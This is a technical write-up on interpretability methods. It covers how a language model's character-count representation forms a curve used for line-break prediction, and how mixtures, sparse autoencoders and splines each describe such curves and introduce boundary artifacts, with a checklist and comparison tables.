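1. Attention heads in the first layers estimate the number of characters in the current line and the width of earlier lines.
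2. Later attention heads, called boundary heads, compare the two numbers to find how much room remains.
3. The model combines the remaining room with the length of the word it expects next, and predicts a line break if the word doesn't fit.

The researchers averaged the activations for each count from 1 to 150. These averages form a twisting curve, and six dimensions capture 95% of their variance. Ten features from a crosscoder, a dictionary method related to the SAE, cover the curve in overlapping stretches, with two or three features active at a time. A reconstruction from the ten features closely matches the averages but has mild kinks near the feature vectors. The measured curve doesn't have these kinks, so they are a small artifact of the description.

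The researchers tested the curve without dividing it into pieces. For a line of 42 characters, they subtracted the average activation for 42 and added the average for another count c:

a_patched = a − m₄₂ + m_c.

Here m_c is the average activation for count c. This change was enough to alter whether the model broke the line when made within the six-dimensional subspace, in three neighbouring early layers and at the last two tokens. The same rule works for every c because all the averages share one coordinate system.

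The boundary heads also apply the same operation at every count along the curve, because an attention head multiplies activations by fixed matrices and compares the results. Before the multiplication, the directions for a character count and a matching line width have a cosine similarity of at most about 0.25. The head's matrices turn the two curves so that each count aligns almost perfectly with a slightly larger line width. The head then attends strongly to the previous line break when the current line is nearly full. One such head responds about equally to 5 and 17 remaining characters, but several heads with different offsets together distinguish them.

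Only the last step, where the model decides whether to break the line, has something like a real boundary. The model represents the space left on the line and the length of the next word in nearly perpendicular subspaces, so a flat surface separates words that fit from words that don't. A surface computed from average activations ranked a real line break above a non-break 91% of the time. The edges between the ten count features don't correspond to any step in the circuit.

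The researchers also used the account to predict a failure. Some heads that count characters respond to the string "@@", which marks positions in records of code changes. Inserting it into ordinary text drew the heads' attention away from the previous line break and disrupted the prediction of the next one. Editing the text is a useful check on any circuit because the result doesn't depend on how the analyst describes the activations.

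Finding a neat curve doesn't show that the network uses it well. *Neural Geometry as a Learning Signal* (2026) compares two ways of fine-tuning a model for line breaking. Training on the task itself gave an average error of 4.6 characters. Training the activations to follow an idealized helix gave better geometric alignment (an R² of 0.34 against 0.19 over counts from 20 to 300) but a larger average error of 7.3 characters.

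### Duplicate links

A piece-by-piece account would split the boundary head's operation into many links. For an activation x at the current token and an activation y at an earlier one, the head's attention score is xᵀMy before scaling, where the matrix M is fixed. Suppose piece k describes x with local coordinates z, and piece l of another mixture describes y with local coordinates w. If that piece has centroid ν_l and loadings V_l, the score is approximately

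(μ_k + W_k z)ᵀ M (ν_l + V_l w).

Multiplying this out gives four terms: a constant, a term in z, a term in w, and a term in both z and w. With ten pieces for the character count and ten for the line width, there are 100 pairs of pieces and up to 400 terms. When x crosses a boundary, all four terms can change abruptly, even though their sum hardly changes. The network doesn't store any of these terms separately, because they all come from M.

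Suppose the network rotates every activation on the circle by 10°. In each of the eight arcs, 78% of the activations stay in the same arc and 22% move into the next one, so the diagram has 16 links for a single rotation. A link within the same arc multiplies the local coordinate by cos 10° ≈ 0.98 and adds 0.17. A link to the next arc multiplies it by cos 35° ≈ 0.82 and, before subtracting the new centroid, adds −0.56. Both kinds of link follow from the same rotation, though someone comparing these numbers could conclude that the network has two mechanisms. If the fitting procedure gave the pieces random directions, some links would also have the opposite sign.

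*When Models Manipulate Manifolds* calls this extra detail a "complexity tax", meaning that the feature-by-feature account can be true but needlessly complicated. This complexity can grow with the size of the dictionary. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* (2025) trained SAEs on points from a circle and found that the loss kept falling until dozens of features covered the circle. The character-count features didn't multiply this way. Dictionaries of three sizes divided the counts into similar ranges, perhaps because the start of the line anchors every fit at the same point. Links that recur across fits can therefore still be duplicates of one another.

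An analyst can test for duplicates by fitting one linear map to the activations from all the pieces together and comparing its error on held-out activations with the error of a separate map for each link. If the errors are about the same, one link is enough. The comparison should use reconstructed activations, since the axes of each piece are arbitrary. If the weights are known, as with M, the analyst can draw the shared operation directly.

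Searching for nodes that are active together will miss the duplicates. Bhalla and colleagues point out that features covering separate stretches of a curve tend to exclude each other, while features that jointly span the whole curve are active together. They therefore group SAE features using both strong positive and strong negative relationships, and on synthetic data the groups matched the known curves and surfaces. The pieces of a mixture are an extreme case of this exclusion because their responsibilities sum to 1.

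Automatic feature labels may not help either. T-Tech's *chasing the counting manifold in open llms* found SAE features with hill-shaped responses to position, but the labels often didn't describe the features' role in counting.

Merging can also combine features that carry different information. *When Models Manipulate Manifolds* describes three features that all respond between about 20 and 45 characters. One is active for every line width, another responds more strongly on wide lines, and a third responds more strongly near the end of the line. Merging them because they respond to the same character counts would remove information about the line width. Analysts should merge links only if they also have the same effect on later nodes when other variables, such as line width, change.

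### A checklist for circuit analysis

1. **Report piece changes.** For each intervention, record the best piece for the base, the source and the patched activation, together with the margins. Give separate results for pairs that share a piece and pairs that don't.
2. **Keep pieces and coordinates together.** Copy both in interventions between pieces, and add their contributions in attribution. Check that the patched activation fits its piece about as well as natural activations do.
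3. **Check the totals.** Compare the sum of the attributions with the actual change in the output over the whole step. A difference may indicate a jump that the derivatives missed.
4. **Merge duplicate links.** Replace several links with one if a single map predicts held-out activations equally well and the links have the same effects downstream. Report the number of links before and after merging.
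5. **Repeat the analysis without boundary points.** Remove the activations with the smallest margins, for example the lowest 5%, and rebuild the circuit. Removing an equally large random sample shows how much the circuit changes through the loss of data alone.
6. **Retest links that disappear.** Such a link may be an artifact, but it may also represent a real switch that operates only near the boundary. Keep the link if the output changes abruptly when unmodified activations cross the boundary in small steps.

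## Reducing boundary errors by changing the description

An analyst can reduce boundary errors by changing the number or rank of the pieces, merging some of them, making neighbouring pieces match where they meet, or replacing flat pieces with another description. Most of these changes reduce one kind of error but introduce another problem.

### More pieces

On a smooth curve, jumps shrink quickly as the number of pieces grows, but more activations end up near a boundary. With eight arcs on the circle and a noise variance of 0.0025, the mixed zones cover 19% of the circle. With sixteen arcs, each zone is still about 9° wide, so together they cover 41%, and discarding boundary points would remove about that share of the data.

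More pieces also require more transition maps and leave fewer activations for fitting each one. The following estimates assume 100 million activations and equally common pieces, each with six neighbours whose centroids are 5 standard deviations from its own.

| | 1K pieces | 8K pieces | 32K pieces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activations per piece | 100,000 | 12,500 | 3,125 |
| Activations in each overlap | 3,600 | 450 | 110 |
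| Transition maps | 3,000 | 24,000 | 96,000 |

With 32,000 pieces, an overlap barely contains the 100 activations needed for the loop test. The actual number may be higher because smaller pieces probably lie closer together.

In language models, the gain in accuracy is modest. Shafran and colleagues compared the mean squared error of their mixtures with that of published SAEs and of K-means on 10 million activations from Wikipedia. K-means replaces each activation with the nearest centroid.

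| Model and layer | SAE | MFA 1K | MFA 8K | MFA 32K | K-means 1K | K-means 8K | K-means 32K |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, layer 6 | 0.592 | 1.098 | 0.896 | 0.800 | 1.530 | 1.265 | 1.104 |
| Gemma, layer 18 | 4.595 | 5.430 | 4.678 | 4.477 | 7.629 | 6.622 | 5.966 |
| Llama, layer 8 | 0.023 | 0.005 | 0.004 | 0.004 | 0.007 | 0.006 | 0.005 |
| Llama, layer 22 | 0.038 | 0.064 | 0.051 | 0.045 | 0.086 | 0.074 | 0.066 |

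Using 32 times as many pieces reduced the MFA error by 18% to 30%. This range excludes layer 8 of Llama, where the values are too rounded to calculate the exact change. Most of the reduction came from increasing the number of pieces to 8K.

According to the text accompanying these results, SAEs have lower error in all settings, but MFA has lower error in four of the twelve comparisons, namely in layer 8 of Llama at every size and in layer 18 of Gemma with 32K pieces. Neither exception is strong evidence for MFA. In layer 8 of Llama, even K-means has lower error than the SAE, so that SAE may fit these activations badly. In layer 18 of Gemma, the mixture stores 352,000 centroids and loadings, over five times as many vectors as the SAE has features.

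Bhalla and colleagues found a much larger gap in favour of SAEs. In layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B, their mixture explained about 55% of the variance, while their 25 SAEs explained between 84% and 96%. They don't report the number or rank of the mixture's pieces, so it's unclear why the mixture did so much worse.

More pieces didn't consistently improve steering either. Shafran and colleagues steered with 250 randomly chosen centroids in each setting. They scored the generated text by comparing it with a description of that centroid's examples, so splitting a broad concept into narrower ones doesn't automatically raise the score.

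### More directions per piece

The K-means results suggest that directions are a better use of storage than centroids. MFA with 1,000 pieces stores only 11,000 vectors, but it matched or beat K-means with 32,000 centroids in every row, to the precision reported. Raising the rank from 10 to 20 would take about as much storage as doubling the number of pieces, because each piece would have 21 vectors instead of 11.

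On a smooth curve that bends through many dimensions, a piece with r directions typically has an error proportional to L^(r+1), where L is its length. Halving the length therefore divides the error by 4 with one direction and by 8 with two. In a language model the benefit will be smaller, because the directions also have to cover the other features that vary within the piece.

Higher rank makes the pieces harder to connect. An affine map between pieces of rank 20 has 420 free parameters, compared with 110 at rank 10, and fitting it requires at least 21 activations instead of 11. The individual axes also become more arbitrary, with 190 free angles per piece instead of 45.

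Shafran and colleagues attribute the remaining gap between their mixtures and SAEs partly to the fixed rank, but they couldn't test this because all 12 of their large mixtures have rank 10. They tried ranks of 10 and 20 for the RAVEL localization tasks and 25 and 50 for the multiple-choice task, but reported only the best combination of settings. A direct test would compare mixtures of equal storage size, such as 8,000 pieces of rank 10 and about 4,200 pieces of rank 20.

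### Merging neighbouring pieces

Merging two pieces removes the boundary between them, but the merged piece usually needs a higher rank. For example, merging two neighbouring arcs of the circle into one 90° arc raises the error at its ends from 0.051 to 0.193 if the merged piece keeps a single direction. A second direction reduces the error to zero because the arc lies in a plane.

The merged covariance shows which directions the new piece needs. If the two pieces make up fractions w₁ and w₂ of the merged data, it is

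C = w₁C₁ + w₂C₂ + w₁w₂(μ₁ − μ₂)(μ₁ − μ₂)ᵀ.

The last term adds the direction between the centroids, so merging two pieces of rank 10 can require up to 21 directions. Explained variance alone is not a reliable way to choose among them. On the merged arc, the second direction accounts for only 4% of the variance, so a rule that keeps 95% would drop it and leave the error at 0.193. Comparing the error before and after merging, both near the old boundary and at the new ends, would reveal the problem.

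Merging pieces can also hide a real gap between them. If the pieces are separate clusters, the new centroid lies in the empty space between them, so the analyst should check for a gap before merging.

Grouping pieces is safer than merging them. Shafran and colleagues linked each centroid to its nearest neighbours and followed these links to collect pieces with related themes. A group still has internal boundaries and needs transition maps, but the analyst no longer has to treat every piece as a separate concept.

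### Penalizing disagreement during fitting

Training can also reward neighbouring pieces for agreeing. A simple penalty uses the squared distance J² between their reconstructions of the same activation, weighted by R₁R₂ so that it applies only where both pieces are plausible. If training minimizes the squared error of the blend plus λ times this penalty, the identity from soft assignment gives

blend error + λR₁R₂J² = R₁e₁² + R₂e₂² − (1 − λ)R₁R₂J².

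With λ = 0, training favours pieces whose errors point in opposite directions, because those errors cancel in the blend. At λ = 1, only each piece's own error counts, not the disagreement between pieces. Training favours agreement between pieces only when λ is above 1.

In the circle example, making the pieces agree fully at their boundaries means moving the eight lines inwards until they form an octagon with its corners on the circle. This removes the jumps, but the mean squared error becomes six times as large, and the error in the middle of each arc rises from 0.026 to 0.076. Removing only a fifth of the jump raises the mean squared error by 20%, but removing half more than doubles it. Sixteen pieces would shrink the jump by seven eighths and also reduce the error, so a penalty makes sense mainly when there is too little data for more pieces.

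Even with the penalty, the local coordinate still changes from +0.383 to −0.383 where two sides of the octagon meet. Fixing this requires a penalty on shared global coordinates, as in the joint training of Roweis, Saul and Hinton. Either kind of penalty can also fall because the overlaps shrink, so the analyst should report the number of activations in each overlap along with the size of the jump. Shafran and colleagues trained on likelihood alone, so their mixtures could serve as the baseline for an experiment with penalties.

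### Covering a curve with overlapping detectors

An SAE can cover a curve without dividing it into exclusive pieces. In the simplest design, each feature has a direction and a threshold, and a ReLU sets its coefficient to zero below the threshold. On the circle, a feature pointing at angle θ_j with threshold t has the coefficient

max(0, cos(θ − θ_j) − t).

For t = 0.71, the feature is active over an arc of about 90°. Its coefficient is zero at the edges and rises to 0.29 in the middle. With eight such features spaced 45° apart, about two would be active at most points on the circle. The reconstruction changes continuously because each feature's coefficient increases gradually from zero.

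In the circle experiment from *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds*, each feature covered a shorter arc as the number of features rose from 4 to 8 to 24. This tiling slightly reduced the total loss, which combines reconstruction error with a penalty for active features.

Whether SAEs avoid the four boundary errors depends on their design and on how the analyst reads them:

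| Error | In an SAE |
|---|---|
| Jump | Absent with a plain ReLU. It returns if features switch on at a nonzero value (JumpReLU) or if only the k largest coefficients count (TopK). |
| Wrong piece | No exclusive assignment exists, but labelling each activation by its strongest feature creates one. |
| Incompatible coordinates | There are no local coordinates to convert. The position on the curve depends on several coefficients together. |
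| Boundary-only concept | Still possible, because an analyst can give each arc its own name. |

SAEs have a clear advantage over mixtures when several curved features occur together. If an activation is the sum of points on three independent circles, a mixture that divides each circle into eight arcs needs 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 pieces to cover all combinations, while an SAE with eight features per circle needs 24 features in total.

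Bhalla and colleagues prove a related limit on methods that describe activations as blends of reference points. If two features lie in perpendicular subspaces and the second always contributes a vector of length at least δ, every accurate reference point is at least about δ away from the first feature's curve. Centroids have the same problem because each represents a particular combination of features.

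### When tiling crowds out rare features

Tiling one curve more finely uses up features that could represent something else. *Understanding sparse autoencoder scaling in the presence of feature manifolds* models this as a problem of dividing N SAE features among the features of the network. It assumes that the network's i-th most common feature occurs with probability p_i ∝ i^−(1+α), and that the loss on it falls as n_i^−β when n_i SAE features cover it. The best division gives every network feature the same benefit from one more SAE feature, which leads to

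n_i ∝ p_i^(1/(1+β)).

If α is smaller than β, the number of network features that the SAE finds grows in proportion to N. If β is smaller than α, it grows only as N^((1+β)/(1+α)). For example, with α = 0.5 and β = 0.05, an SAE ten times larger finds only about five times as many features. In a simulation where only the most common feature was a curve and β was much smaller than α, an SAE with 100 million features found about 3 million network features.

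It isn't clear whether real SAEs have this problem. On hollow spheres of six to eight dimensions, β was about 0.05. But when the points also varied in distance from the centre, the loss stopped improving at around two SAE features per dimension, enough for one in each direction along every axis. According to the paper, the second case is more realistic and is probably the strongest argument against real SAEs having this problem.

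The estimate of α is also doubtful. In two SAEs for Gemma, feature frequency fell with exponents of −0.57 and −0.74, from which the researchers infer an α between about 0.5 and 0.7. But the exponent in the model is −(1+α), so these values would make α negative. Direct evidence of tiling was weak too. In layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, few SAE features pointed in nearly the same direction as another feature. In the SAE that the researchers examined more closely, the nearest neighbours of these features did not activate once in over 250 million tokens.

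### How SAEs cover curves in Llama

Bhalla and colleagues tested five SAE designs on layer 19 of Llama-3.1-8B: the standard ReLU, JumpReLU, TopK, BatchTopK and Matryoshka. They trained SAEs with 32,768 or 65,536 features on 500 million tokens. The main analysis used only the SAEs that explained more than 85% of the variance. To find curved features, they wrote or collected texts that varied one property, such as temperature, age, colour or year.

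For each property, Bhalla and colleagues added SAE features one at a time, always choosing the one that explained the most remaining variance. The reconstruction kept improving well beyond the number of dimensions in the flat subspace that contains the curve, which is about how many features the SAE would have needed if it had captured the curve compactly. They call this dilution, meaning that many overlapping features represent the curve together but no small group of them spans it.

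Single features can give a misleading picture of the variable. When the variable was the year, most SAEs had some features that responded to the last digit, and so activated every ten years, and others that responded to the decade. No single one of these features identifies the year. When the researchers coloured each point by its strongest feature, the areas around the weekdays had different shapes in different SAE designs, so these boundaries depend on the SAE as well as the network.

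The shape of the whole curve was more stable than the individual features. The directions of features from different SAEs matched only weakly, but their coefficients matched strongly on activations from the same curve. An analyst should therefore interpret the features of a curve together. Automatic grouping recovered temperature, colour and political bias in one BatchTopK SAE, and found a new group related to measurement uncertainty in scientific texts. But Bhalla and colleagues consider such grouping unreliable because many features respond to more than one thing.

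### Fitting one smooth curve

If the variable is known, a smooth curve can replace the straight pieces. A cubic spline joins cubic polynomials so that their position, slope and second derivative match where they meet. It still consists of pieces, but it doesn't jump between them, and one coordinate runs along the entire curve. A closed spline through eight evenly spaced points on the circle misses the circle by about 0.001, compared with 0.051 for the straight pieces.

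Wurgaft, Rager and colleagues (2026), in *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior*, fitted such curves to layer 28 of Llama 3.1 8B. They used questions about weekdays, months, letters and ages, such as "What day is four days after Monday?", and proceeded in three steps:

1. Reduce the activations to 64 dimensions with PCA.
2. Average all activations with the same correct answer to get one centroid per value, such as Wednesday.
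3. Fit a cubic spline that passes exactly through the centroids.

They then replaced the model's activation with each of 50 points along the spline between two values, and compared the outputs with those from 50 points along a straight line. On the spline, the probability moved through the values in order, for example from Monday through Tuesday and Wednesday to Thursday, while on the straight line it often skipped the values in between.

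The researchers measured how natural the outputs were by fitting a second curve to the model's ordinary output probabilities and calculating the outputs' average distance from it. The distance between two sets of probabilities p and q is −log Σ√(p_i q_i). A lower average means more natural outputs.

| Task | Spline | Straight line |
|---|---|---|
| Weekdays | 0.34 | 0.93 |
| Months | 0.36 | 1.09 |
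| Letters | 2.42 | 6.95 |
| Ages | 5.21 | 13.49 |

The spline was better by a factor of 2.8 on average. The absolute values are harder to interpret. Under the stated formula, an average distance of 5.21 would mean that the outputs had almost no overlap with ordinary ones, but Wurgaft and colleagues describe the paths as close to the curve. The published scores may therefore use a different scale. If the scales differ only by a constant factor, the ratios are unchanged.

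The researchers also worked backward, searching for activations that would produce a given sequence of natural outputs. The resulting paths followed the spline better than a straight line did, with an R² of 0.75 to 0.78 for weekdays, months and letters and 0.47 for ages, compared with 0.23 to 0.42 for straight lines. This supports the idea that the curve matters to the network's computation, because the search targeted the outputs, not the spline.

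The baseline in these experiments was a single straight line between the two end values, which can cut across the whole curve. The experiments therefore don't show that a smooth curve steers better than a chain of flat pieces. A fairer baseline would be a path of short straight steps through the centroids in between. Bhalla and colleagues used such steps and also found smooth changes in the output.

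To fit a spline, the analyst must know the concept and the order of its values. For letters and ages, Wurgaft and colleagues supplied the order. For weekdays and months, they calculated it from the angle of each centroid in the first two principal components, so they only had to supply the labels and choose a closed curve. In an extension to two-dimensional surfaces, they supplied the position of every point on a grid or cylinder. They list fitting splines and surfaces without such knowledge as a goal for future work.

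A smooth curve can also hide a real boundary. A spline through the seven weekdays has a point halfway between Monday and Tuesday, although Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim found no sign that the network uses such states. A poorly estimated centroid also bends the curve, because the spline must pass through it exactly. This is a concern for the letters task, which had only 48 prompts, or about two per letter.

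### Which description to use

| Purpose | Suggested description | Main precaution |
|---|---|---|
| Explore an unfamiliar layer | A mixture with groups of neighbouring pieces | Repeat with different numbers of pieces |
| Study variation within one region | One piece with enough directions | Check the error at its edges |
| Compare positions across several pieces | A mixture with tested transition maps | Keep enough activations in each overlap |
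| Separate features that occur together | An SAE with grouped features | Don't treat each feature as its own concept |
| Follow or steer a known, ordered variable | A spline through its centroids | Check that intermediate values exist |

An analyst can first use a mixture or an SAE to find a group of activations that seems to vary along a curve, then write prompts for known values of the variable that seems to change along it and fit a spline to the resulting activations. If a single flat subspace fits those activations equally well on held-out prompts, it is better because it has no boundaries and doesn't require an ordering.
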